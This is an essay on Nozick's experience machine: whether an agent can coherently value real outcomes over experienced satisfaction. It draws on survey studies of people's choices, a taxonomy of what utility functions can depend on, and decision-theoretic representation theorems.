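# Can an agent coherently value real outcomes over experienced satisfaction?

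## The experience machine and four things an agent could value

The experience machine is an imaginary device that gives its user any experiences they choose while their body floats in a tank. The philosopher Robert Nozick used it in *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), to ask whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside. He concluded that something else does matter, because he expected his readers to refuse to plug in.

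Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue against hedonism, the theory that pleasure and pain alone make a life good or bad for the person who lives it. But someone who refuses to enter the machine also appears to care whether certain things are true, not only whether they seem true. Whether an agent can hold such preferences consistently is a question for decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices should fit together.

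### The scenario and three reasons to refuse

In the 1974 version, the user floats in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate her brain through electrodes, so that she thinks and feels that she is writing a great novel, making a friend, or reading an interesting book. She chooses her experiences in advance from a large library, two years' worth at a time. After each two years, she leaves the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next set. While in the tank, she doesn't know she is there and believes everything is really happening.

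Nozick rules out several easy reasons for refusing to plug in. Other people can plug in too, so no one has to stay outside to look after them. He tells readers to ignore who services the machines, and he suggests that a few moments of distress beforehand should count for little against a lifetime of bliss.

Nozick revised the thought experiment in *The Examined Life* (1989) so that the user can enter the machine for the rest of her life and forgets having done so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats this version as more effective because it compares one whole life with another. A reader of the earlier version might refuse simply because leaving the machine every two years would be depressing. Nozick also asks whether the machine offers the very best life, or ties for best, and not just whether it is better than a life of torture, as plenty of people would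 judge it to be. He sets aside whether anyone can know that they are not already plugged in, and whether the machine's experiences form a real world of their own.

Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug in. The first is that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them, and often they want the experience only because they already want to do the thing. The second is that people want to be a certain sort of person, and he says someone who has spent years in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind nor witty. As he states it, this is probably the weakest of the three, since a sleeping person does not stop being kind. The preprogramming strengthens it somewhat, because a user who makes no choices has no occasion to be brave. The third is that people want contact with reality. The tank confines its user to a world that people have made,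 and it can only simulate contact with anything deeper. Nozick thinks this explains why people quarrel so fiercely over psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a way to reach a deeper reality.

Most people in the surveys that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports also refuse, though what moves them is a separate matter.

### Wanting something and wanting the experience of it

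The 1989 text contains a second case, which involves no machine. A man takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children. He never finds out that the critics and his friends only pretend to admire his work, his wife has secret affairs, and his children detest him. Few people would wish this life on their own children, however pleasant it feels. Nozick's explanation is that the man values certain facts and "wants them to be so", and his pleasure comes afterwards, from believing that they are.

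For example, let p be the claim "my friend is loyal". The friend may or may not be loyal, and may or may not seem loyal, which gives four cases.

| | Seems loyal | Seems disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| Is loyal | the trusted friend | the wronged friend |
| Is disloyal | the undetected fraud | the exposed fraud |

An agent who wants only to experience p as true is indifferent between the trusted friend and the undetected fraud, while an agent who wants only p to be true is indifferent between the trusted friend and the wronged friend. Most people presumably want both. The dispute is over whether an agent can coherently prefer the trusted friend to the undetected fraud when her experience will be the same in both cases for as long as she lives. If she can, then wanting p to be true is a different desire from wanting to experience p as true.

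The extra warmth of feeling connected to a real friend cannot explain why she prefers the real friend to the fraud, because she feels that warmth in both cases. Nozick's machine can likewise give its user an illusory feeling of contact with reality.

People voice such preferences outside philosophy too. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be far more fun than the science. Yudkowsky granted that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. The two men agreed about how the pills might feel but disagreed about whether that feeling was the thing to want.

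### The vocabulary of choice

A proposition is a claim that is true or false of the world, such as "it is raining at noon". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that philosophers commonly identify a proposition with a set of possible worlds, which in this example is all the worlds where it rains at noon. A world state is a full description of how things are. It covers both the sour milk in a closed fridge and the memory of the person who thinks the milk is fresh.

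Observations are the data that reach an agent through its senses or sensors, like the number on a bathroom scale. A broken scale can show the same number for two different weights, so one observation can fit many world states. Experience is what it is like for someone to live through something, such as tasting coffee. Machines with cameras have observations, but that doesn't settle whether any of them have experiences.

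Beliefs, in decision theory, come in degrees. A mountaineer who thinks a storm unlikely but possible might give it a probability of 20 percent.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, and we assign Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok gets 3/4. These numbers represent how strongly she prefers one destination to another, not amounts of pleasure, so maximising utility does not mean maximising a feeling. Much confusion about the experience machine comes from taking "utility" to mean satisfaction.

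Expected utility is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is:

EU(option) = Σ P(outcome given the option) × u(outcome)

A walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella when it might rain. Walking without one has a utility of 10 if she stays dry and 0 if she gets soaked, while walking with one has a utility of 7 in any weather. If the chance of rain is 40 percent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is less than 7, so she should take it. If the chance of rain is below 30 percent, she should leave it at home.

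In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, propositions are the objects of both belief and desire. A person can judge both how likely rain is and how welcome it would be. "My friend is loyal" and "my friend seems loyal to me" are two different propositions, so an agent can give each its own probability and desirability. The remaining question is whether such preferences can satisfy the axioms, such as transitivity, that a utility function requires.

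### What utility can depend on

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, classifies what an agent could value. It draws a "Cartesian" boundary between an agent and its environment, meaning that it treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on. The environment has a state, and the agent has an internal state, such as a set of memories. In a repeating loop, the agent's action changes the environment, the changed environment produces an observation, and the observation changes the agent's internal state. A utility function could depend on any of four things in this loop: the environment's state, the agent's internal state, its actions, or its observations.

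| Utility depends on | Artificial example | Human example |
|---|---|---|
| environment states | a machine that values only the number of paperclips in the universe | a utilitarian who gives her own life no weight |
| observations | a video-game player that values the sight of the score | someone who would enter the experience machine |
| internal states | a "happiness bot" that cares only about being happy | someone who values only her own pleasure |
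| actions | a "twitch-bot" that just wants to twitch | a deontologist, who judges acts by duty and not by results |

The post labels the four kinds E, O, I and A and lets the utility function take any combination of them as its input. The agent maximises the expected sum of that function over time. There are four pure types and eleven mixtures, and ordinary people are almost certainly mixtures. Someone who cares about both her children's welfare and her own happiness, for example, has a utility function over environment states and internal states.

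Two broader terms cut across this table. An outcome-valuing agent's utility depends on facts about the world beyond its own observations and mental states. An observation-valuing agent's utility depends only on what it observes, including any reward signal.

The post distinguishes valuing observations from valuing pleasure. Someone who values observations wants the experiences of writing the novel, making the friend and hearing the applause. Someone who values only pleasure would be just as satisfied with a wire in the brain that produced pleasure without those experiences. She would also enter the tank, but only as a means to pleasure. Nozick's machine does not fit neatly into either category, because its electrodes supply thoughts and feelings as well as sights and sounds. Whether that counts as changing the user's observations or her internal states depends on where one draws the boundary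 between agent and environment, and *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* acknowledges that no such boundary exists in nature.

Two other machines in Nozick's 1974 text make it doubtful that a person who refuses the experience machine belongs in the row for environment states. The transformation machine turns its user into whatever sort of person she would like to be, and the result machine brings about in the world any result that she would have produced. A user of all three machines would have the observations, internal states and environment states that she wanted. Nozick does not work through this combination, but he says that what disturbs him about all these devices is "their living of our lives for us". A utility function that counts only finished novels leaves out this loss, since the novel exists whether she writes it or the machine produces it.

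So his refuser has a mixed utility function. If she wants to have written the novel, her utility depends jointly on her actions and the environment. If she wants contact with reality, it depends on whether her beliefs fit the facts, which is a relation between internal states and environment states. Both are easy to express, because a function with several inputs can take a higher value when they match. Alternatively, the modeller can include her authorship in the description of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that decision theory generally allows this: if an act involves lying, every outcome of that act can include the fact that the agent lied.

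Refusal alone does not prove any of this about a particular person. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes Alice, who cares about the environment and refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. Because Alice learns everything through observation, a utility function over observations can predict the same behaviour if it assigns an enormous negative value to observing herself enter the simulation. The post favours describing Alice as caring about the environment because that description is simpler and needs no such penalty. This is a reasonable basis for guessing what Alice values, but it does not prove the guess correct.

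*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* does hold that behaviour can sometimes rule out a type. For example, it argues that an agent that ever varies its actions cannot have a utility function over actions alone. A commenter objected that a function that assigns zero to everything makes all behaviour optimal, and the reply conceded that the argument must also assume that no two courses of events have equal utility. What an agent values is therefore a fact about how it represents and ranks its options, and its choices are often ambiguous evidence of that fact.

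### Coherent preferences and good ones

Even if someone who refuses the experience machine has perfectly coherent preferences, that does not show she is right to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the requirements of decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. A collector who would rather own a forged Vermeer than a real one meets those requirements if her other preferences are consistent with that one, and so does a person who wants only pleasant sensations.

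Nozick makes a stronger claim than that preferring real outcomes is coherent. He holds that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that people desire it because it is important. He denies that the machine falls short merely because it doesn't give people what they desire. An agent can coherently prefer real outcomes even if this claim about value is false.

The argument against hedonism needs a difficult step from preference to value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that most people value wealth, yet nobody makes a mistake merely by not valuing it. Similarly, the majority's preference for reality cannot by itself establish that reality is good for everyone. The article finds a more modest argument more convincing, which is that the best explanation for why reality matters to so many people is that it really is valuable. But people might instead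 refuse the machine out of bias or because they misread the scenario. Those explanations would not make their preference incoherent, since a preference that began as a bias may still satisfy every axiom.

Some philosophers tie well-being to desire, so that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On this view, the experience machine is bad for anyone who wants contact with reality. But the view also implies that the minority who want to plug in would be better off inside, which many of those who refuse would deny. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, therefore questions the conventional wisdom that the thought experiment refutes hedonism but doesn't threaten desire-based theories.

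What is good for a person can also differ from what she should do all things considered. A mother might accept hedonism as a theory of well-being and believe that life in the tank would be best for her, but stay out because her children need her. She is not the person in the table who values only her own pleasure, because the table classifies agents by what they want, which can differ from what they think would be best for them.

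## What people say about the machine, and why

Nozick expected his readers to refuse the machine, but he never polled them. Philosophers began polling people around 2010 and soon found that the answers depend a good deal on the wording of the offer. This matters to anyone who wants to model someone who refuses. If people stay out because they dislike change, or because they suspect the electrodes will fail, their refusal is poor evidence that they want their beliefs to be true.

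### How many refuse

In August 2012, Dan Weijers, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, surveyed four classes of first-year students, two in philosophy and two in marketing. He reported the results in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). Each student responded to one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's own scenario, 66 (84 percent) chose reality.

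Other versions drew fewer refusals. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter text in *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018), and 71 percent refused, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), a set of workshop slides, Weijers describes asking 140 American users of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, about a machine that offered vastly more enjoyable experiences and freedom from illness and disability. Of these, 58 percent refused. The wording and the respondents both differed between the surveys, so it is hard to say what lowered the figure.

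Weijers also asked his students to explain their choices. Among those who refused Nozick's machine, 34 percent gave reasons that contradicted the terms of the scenario, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction. Another 9 percent said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing", and 12 percent wrote nothing informative. Weijers grants that the students may have invented some of these reasons afterward, because people often can't tell why they made a choice. The reasons only suggest which explanations are worth testing.

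Basil Smith (2011), in *Can We Test the Experience Machine?*, argues that nobody filling in a questionnaire can take up the state of mind of a person who actually faces the decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people may judge better when they are calm. Smith's objection is serious if we want to predict who would enter a real machine, but it has less force if we want to know what people value on reflection.

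### Attachment to the life one already has

Status quo bias is an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) illustrates it with an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar, at random, for completing a survey. They could swap freely, but only about 10 percent did, even though about half should have received the item they liked less.

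A person who hears Nozick's offer already has a life, and may overvalue it in the same way. One remedy is the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006. It reverses the choice, so that the person is already in the machine. In Weijers's version, a philosopher at a conference learns that she has been living in a machine. She takes a pill to look at reality and finds it a little duller, with nearly all her friends and family either in machines or nonexistent. Weijers says that far more people choose the machine in this version, but he relies on his impression of audiences and gives no count.

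Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, ran the reversal as an experiment. In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man apologises for a mix-up, tells you that your brain is plugged into an experience machine and your entire life has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to leave. De Brigard split 72 American undergraduates into three groups of 24 and varied what he told them about life outside the machine. Of those told nothing, 54 percent wanted to leave, as did half of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Only three of those told they were really inmates of a maximum security prison, or 13 percent, wanted to leave.

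The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares that last figure with the large majority who refuse to plug in, and attributes the gap to status quo bias. But that figure comes from the prison version, and even someone who cares a great deal about truth might prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. As Weijers notes, De Brigard also never gave his students Nozick's original scenario, so the comparison is between different people under different conditions.

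The group that heard nothing about the outside is more informative. If attachment to the familiar explained every refusal, nearly all of them should have stayed, yet 13 of the 24 chose to leave the only life they could remember. Some may have been curious or hoped for something better, and 24 answers are not many, but any status quo bias would have made them more likely to stay. De Brigard then tried a version which added that life outside was "not at all like" the life they had known, and 59 percent stayed. Smith found that 71 percent stayed, using a more varied sample from two countries and a scenario that put more emphasis on having to start again. Familiarity evidently affects the choice, but it is very unlikely to be the only reason people refuse the machine.

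Reversing the scenario doesn't remove the bias either. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that De Brigard's students had the machine as their status quo, so the bias now favoured the machine. Weijers had tried to balance the two sides with a scenario about a stranger named Boris. Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one for the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. About 55 percent of the 77 students who read this version picked the machine, compared with 16 percent for Nozick's version.

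Status quo bias may explain only part of that shift. In his 2018 slides, Weijers splits a difference of about 40 points into three steps. Removing irrelevant details from the scenario accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and the half-and-half history for another 12. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken the bias, but only the half-and-half history was included purely to neutralise it, and the evidence for its effect is thin. In a 2011 run, 60 percent of 124 students picked the machine for a Boris with that history and 48 percent of 93 for a Boris without it, a borderline statistically significant difference.

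De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, again points to status quo bias and risk aversion as reasons to doubt that people who refuse the machine value reality itself. His doubt is reasonable for Nozick's original scenario, but it is harder to extend to the 45 percent who chose a less enjoyable real life for Boris. Their own lives were not at stake, and Boris would never have known the difference.

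### Distrust of the machine

People don't always accept Nozick's stipulation that the machine works perfectly. Guido Löhr (2019), in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense*, tested whether philosophers are better than laypeople at accepting the scenario as described, and found little evidence that they are. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality either rejected part of the scenario or embellished it, compared with 39 percent of the laypeople. The philosophers' answers were also only slightly more consistent across different versions of the machine.

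Some published philosophers also doubt that the machine would work as Nozick described. Ben Bramble claimed in 2016 that artificial intelligence was too primitive in its language and facial expressions for the machine to supply the pleasures of love and friendship, although Nozick had stipulated that it does. Bramble also worried that wiping the user's memory might replace her with somebody else. Christopher Belshaw (2014) similarly argued that an unexceptional person would think it odd to find herself rivalling Proust, so the machine would have to alter her mind drastically to keep her convinced. Anyone who believes that she would not survive the procedure has an excellent reason to refuse that has nothing to do with truth.

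However, it isn't always clear what counts as distrust. Weijers classed some students as having overactive imaginations because they called the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is unfair, since the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out.

Hindriks and Douven tried to avoid the problem by replacing the machine with pills, which are less alarming. While 29 percent of their respondents would enter the machine, 53 percent would take a pill that gave them pleasurable experiences, and 89 percent would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. The rise from 29 to 53 percent fits a distrust of outlandish technology, but it fits a preference for truth about as well. The experience pill doesn't change the user's perception of the world, so she still sees her real friends and just feels better. Someone who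 wants contact with reality therefore gives up far less by taking the pill than by entering the machine. The popularity of the functioning pill fits Nozick's claim that people want to do things, since better functioning helps them do more.

Kelly Inglis (2021) removed the simulation and asked students at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being plugged into a machine that provides a constant, heroin-like high. Only 5.3 percent thought this a good future that we should desire to achieve. That is some evidence that people want more than pleasure, but little evidence that they value truth, because a person who cared only about having rich and varied experiences would also reject a permanent high.

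### Ties to other people

One of the philosophers in Löhr's study wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Another answer was that a girlfriend would be sad. Weijers's students also mentioned responsibilities to others, although Nozick had told readers to set these aside. Such answers are unhelpful in the debate about hedonism because they concern duty rather than the person's own good.

Refusals made for someone else's sake are useful evidence for the modeller. A woman who stays out of the machine for her son's sake cares how her son actually fares. Inside, she would experience a contented son whatever happened to the real one, so her experience would not determine whether she had got what she wanted. Her motive is moral rather than a love of truth as such, but it still concerns the world outside her head.

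Smith suspected that relationships explained much of De Brigard's result too, since leaving the machine would mean losing everyone you know. Weijers tested the idea in 2018 with a second group of 101 people. They read the same scenario as the first group of 140, but were also told that all their family and friends had already accepted machines of their own. They would have no further contact with these people, in reality or in a machine, though their own machine would supply enhanced versions of them. In this group, 68 percent said they should enter, compared with 42 percent in the first.

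Weijers takes this to mean that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. A concern for pleasure may be enough to explain the shift, because the real world had become a lonely place. Or real friends and relatives may have been a large part of what people wanted from reality in the first place. The first survey lends some support to the second explanation. Its machine also offered enhanced versions of people's favourite companions, and 58 percent turned it down. If they did so because they wanted their actual friends, then an apparent preference for reality in general is often a wish for something quite specific to be true.

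The slides also report that, in the first survey, people who were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to say they would enter the machine. Weijers tested many traits without correcting for multiple comparisons, and he calls this "fishing".

### Truth at no extra cost

All these scenarios set truth against pleasure. Another approach holds pleasure fixed. Roger Crisp (2006), himself a hedonist, compares a rich life of writing, discovery and love with a life in the machine that feels exactly the same. Eden Lin (2016) defends the same kind of comparison, partly because neither life has to change, so status quo bias can't affect the judgment.

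Rowland turned this comparison into a survey of 81 Mechanical Turk users, with a new version of Boris. This Boris has had half his best experiences in the machine and half in reality, and he will be equally happy whichever he chooses. The machine is extraordinarily safe and will not break. Seventy-three respondents said he should choose the real life. Written explanations from seven of the other eight showed that they had ticked the wrong box or thought, despite the scenario's terms, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

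The survey had no option for "it makes no difference", the answer a convinced hedonist would want to give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this omission undermines the study. Rowland's defence is fairly persuasive. Only one of the 73 respondents wrote that the choice made no difference, most said that reality matters in itself, and indifferent people should have split about evenly between the two options.

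Weijers and Nicholls (2018) have a better objection, which they call the freebie problem. Nobody should be completely certain that experience is all that matters. If there is even a small chance that reality matters too, it is sensible to choose reality when doing so means giving up nothing. The 90 percent may therefore have chosen it for Boris as a precaution. Weijers and Nicholls propose going back to scenarios in which people must give up one good to get the other.

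This objection weakens the case against hedonism more than it affects how we model an agent's preferences. Suppose a woman chooses the real life only because she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that reality matters. Her preference is weak and tentative, but she still ranks one life above another that would feel identical. No utility function that depends on experience alone can represent that ranking.

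Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) suspect that moral concerns also influence these responses, because the real novelist and scientist contributes something to the world and her double in the machine does not. The same answer applies, because a preference for the world to really have the discovery is a preference about the world.

### Could the desire for truth be a desire for pleasure?

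Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) gives hedonists another reply. He can accept that people want to live in reality, because he argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including this one. Real friends and real successes usually make us happier than counterfeit ones, so we come to want the real thing, and we still want it when an imaginary machine breaks the link between reality and happiness. If he is right, refusing the machine is no evidence that anything except pleasure is good for us. Hewitt (2009) adds that people cannot see where such preferences come from, and that thinking harder about them may not help.

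The full-strength version of Silverstein's argument depends on psychological hedonism, the theory that pleasure is the only thing that ultimately motivates anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who refuse the machine look like counterexamples to that theory, since they choose the option they have just heard is less pleasant. A psychological hedonist has to say that an unconscious desire for pleasure somehow leads them to choose less of it.

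A more modest version is plausible. Some people may refuse the machine because the thought of entering it distresses them now, just as people put off going to the dentist even when they know they will be glad they went. Nozick told them to disregard this distress, but they may not be able to. Rowland's respondents, however, were not being asked to enter the machine themselves. A hedonist could reply that the thought of Boris living in the real world pleased them more, but the obvious explanation for that is that they already preferred his life to be real.

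What a person wants can also differ from what led them to want it. A man may have learned to cook to save money and still want to cook now that he is rich. If we offered him the savings in cash to stop cooking, he would refuse. Likewise, a woman may have come to want loyal friends because they made her happy, but if she now refuses a happier life among simulated ones, she is no longer treating loyalty as a means to happiness. Even if Silverstein's account of the origin of her desire were entirely correct, the modeller would still have to represent the desire she has now.

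### What a modeller needs from the surveys

The surveys bear on the first step of the argument against hedonism as Weijers and Nicholls present it, the inference from people's refusals to the claim that reality matters to them for its own sake. A modeller needs only this step. *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) describes how hedonists use the variant scenarios to deny that a preference for reality is widespread. Even if they are right, the model requires only that some people have some preferences whose satisfaction depends on more than their own experience. Given Boris's 45 percent and the parents who would not abandon their children, it is hard to believe that nobody has such preferences.

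Someone can value contact with reality for its own sake and still think that great pleasure can be worth more. Rowland calls this view "pleasure-weighted non-hedonism". Suppose a life's utility is its enjoyment on a scale from 0 to 10, plus 3 if it is lived in reality, and the machine provides an enjoyment of 9. Someone with this utility function gives the following answers.

| Real life on offer | Utility of the real life | Utility of the machine | Choice |
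|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, enjoyment 7 | 10 | 9 | reality |
| dull, enjoyment 5 | 8 | 9 | machine |
| prison, enjoyment 1 | 4 | 9 | machine |
| as happy as the machine, enjoyment 9 | 12 | 9 | reality |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles the majority answers to Nozick's machine, Weijers's Boris case, De Brigard's prison case and Rowland's Boris case. One person could consistently give all four answers.

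This function cannot represent someone who would refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it when the choice is between the same two lives. She ranks each life above the other, unless we count the loss of her familiar life as part of the outcome. De Brigard and Weijers gave each student only one scenario, so their results don't show how common such people are. Löhr gave the same people several versions and found that some refused the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it. Those two answers need not conflict, because a person can want the truth for herself and still think that a stranger would be better off happy.

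## How a utility function can value facts nobody observes

Decision theorists build utility functions from preferences, and these can include preferences about things a person will never find out. A utility function can therefore give a life higher utility for being real, even when the person living it can't tell. This seems wrong to anyone who thinks of utility as satisfaction, because a fact she never learns can't satisfy her.

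Representation theorems prove that anyone whose preferences have a certain structure ranks her options as if she were maximising expected utility. The most influential, according to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, are those of Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, Leonard Savage, and Richard Jeffrey. The theorems differ in what kinds of things the preferences rank, and this difference matters a good deal for valuing facts nobody observes.

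### Four axioms and no list of outcomes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern start with a set of mutually exclusive outcomes. A lottery gives each outcome a probability. They then impose four axioms on how a person compares lotteries.

- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, she prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
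- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 30 percent chance of A (and otherwise C) to a 30 percent chance of B (and otherwise C). The same goes for any other C and any other chance above zero.

If her preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Only the zero and the unit of u are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

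Completeness is a demanding requirement, since few people have a settled view on every pair of lotteries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that a person could fill in the gaps in their preferences without breaking the other rules.

The axioms don't restrict what an outcome can be. It can be a sum of money, a holiday, a sensation or the whole history of the world. A theorist who includes only experiences in the set of outcomes will get a utility function over experiences, but she chose that restriction before applying the axioms. Anyone who thinks rational people can care only about experience needs a separate argument.

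### The friend again, with numbers

Suppose a woman gives these utilities to four possible worlds.

| World | Is her friend loyal? | Does he seem loyal? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| trusted friend | yes | yes | 10 |
| wronged friend | yes | no | 7 |
| undetected fraud | no | yes | 2 |
| exposed fraud | no | no | 0 |

She wants her friend both to be loyal and to seem loyal, but his being loyal matters much more to her. She must choose between the wronged friend for certain and a coin toss between the trusted friend and the undetected fraud. The coin toss guarantees that her friend will seem loyal, but its expected utility is (10 + 2)/2 = 6, while the wronged friend has a utility of 7. She therefore chooses the wronged friend, even though she will believe for the rest of her life that he let her down.

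She would switch to the gamble if the chance of the trusted friend rose above 5/8, because 10 × 5/8 + 2 × 3/8 = 7. The 7 reflects only this break-even point and doesn't measure her happiness in that world, where she would presumably be miserable.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities in such gambles as given. Ramsey, writing in the 1920s, wanted to measure a person's beliefs and values together, which required what he called ethically neutral propositions. A proposition is ethically neutral for someone if she doesn't care about it for its own sake, so two worlds that differ only in whether it is true are equally good to her. "The coin lands heads" is usually one. MacBride, Marion and colleagues (2023), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, explain how to use such a proposition, with a probability of one half, to measure differences in utility. If someone is indifferent between "world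 1 if heads, world 4 if tails" and "world 2 if heads, world 3 if tails", then the difference in utility between worlds 1 and 2 equals the difference between worlds 3 and 4.

For example, the woman values "trusted friend if heads, exposed fraud if tails" at 5 and "wronged friend if heads, undetected fraud if tails" at 4.5. She prefers the first gamble, which shows that her friend's seeming loyal is worth more to her when he is loyal (3 points) than when he isn't (2 points). The test wouldn't work if the gambles depended on whether her friend is loyal instead of on a coin. She cares whether he is loyal, so the value of his loyalty would get mixed up with the value of the prizes, and one of the prizes would be a disloyal friend on condition that he is loyal.

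Ramsey needed a special class of ethically neutral propositions only because people value other propositions for their own sake. A hedonist could agree and insist that the propositions she values this way are all about her own feelings. Ramsey's system therefore allows the woman's concern for her friend's loyalty without requiring anyone to share it. Philosophers have often questioned the notion of ethical neutrality, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a new representation theorem that doesn't rely on it.

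### Worlds that feel the same

The woman's utilities can't be a disguised measure of experience, and the proof is short. Let e(w) stand for everything she ever experiences in world w, and suppose that her utility depends on experience alone. Then there is some function f such that u(w) = f(e(w)) for every world. Take any two worlds w and v that feel the same to her, so that e(w) = e(v). It follows that

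u(w) = f(e(w)) = f(e(v)) = u(v)

and she is indifferent between them. So if she strictly prefers one world to another that feels the same, no function of experience can represent her preferences. The converse also holds. If she is indifferent between all worlds that feel the same, we can define f(x) as the utility of any world containing experience x, and it makes no difference which one we pick.

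An agent can assign a utility of 10 to having a trusted friend and 2 to having a fraud she never detects, even though the two feel the same to her. Even a gap of a hundredth of a point would show that her utility function depends on more than her experience.

Such a preference doesn't make her ranking circular, because her utilities are 10, 7, 2 and 0, and no numbers can satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). A circular ranking would be a problem because someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what she had at the start, only poorer. The other three axioms hold as well, because anyone who ranks lotteries by their expected utility satisfies all four, whatever the utilities are assigned to.

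Since she can't tell the two worlds apart, a con artist could still charge her for a loyal friend and supply a fraud. She would be worse off by her own standards and never know it. But he would be exploiting a false belief, just as a dishonest jeweller exploits a customer who can't tell diamonds from glass, and nobody thinks that customer's preference for diamonds is incoherent.

### Savage's impossible acts

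Savage's theorem derives an agent's probabilities, as well as her utilities, from her preferences. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage distinguishes states of the world, which the agent can't control, from consequences, which are what she cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Leaving the umbrella at home, for instance, assigns "soaked" to rain and "dry" to sunshine.

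Savage's derivation of utilities needs an assumption that he left out of his postulates, namely that for every consequence there is a constant act, which produces that consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, show the trouble with this assumption using Savage's own example of a man finishing an omelette. His wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he has a sixth that may be rotten. If it is good and he adds it to the bowl, he gets a six-egg omelette. The constant act for that consequence would have to produce a good six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten.

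That would take a miracle, but the woman's case involves a contradiction. Suppose the states are "my friend is loyal" and "my friend is disloyal", and one consequence is "my friend is loyal and seems so". The constant act for this consequence must bring it about even in the state where he is disloyal. The economist Peter Fishburn pointed out in 1970 that two states might have no possible consequences in common. This is true of her two states, because each of her four worlds specifies whether he is loyal.

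Experiences cause far less trouble. Her friend can seem loyal in either state, so we can at least conceive of a constant act that yields the appearance of loyalty. Nozick's machine comes close to such an act, since it supplies the same experiences whatever happens outside the tank. Savage's framework therefore suits someone who values only experience better than it suits someone who values facts, but this is a quirk of the formalism and not evidence about what people can coherently want.

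One way out is to describe the consequences in less detail. We could make "he seems loyal" the consequence, which is possible in both states, and say that it is worth 10 if he is loyal and 2 if he isn't. Savage rejected this approach. In another of his examples, a woman going on a picnic must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet. The value of owning a racquet depends on whether there is a court nearby, so he insisted on describing the consequences more fully, such as sitting on a beach with a new racquet while one's friends swim. But adding detail makes it harder to imagine the same consequence in every state.

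Thin consequences also make it hard to work out what she believes. Suppose she is 75 percent confident that a friend who seems loyal is loyal. His seeming loyal then has an expected utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. Someone who is only 50 percent confident, but gives the two cases utilities of 15 and 1, also gets 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 1 = 8. If we rescale all of the second person's other utilities in the same way, the two will agree about every act, and we can't tell from their choices which of them trusts her friend more. *State-Dependent Utilities* illustrates the problem with two currencies and an uncertain exchange rate. A fixed sum in one currency varies in value in the other, and the probabilities we derive depend on which sums we treat as constant.

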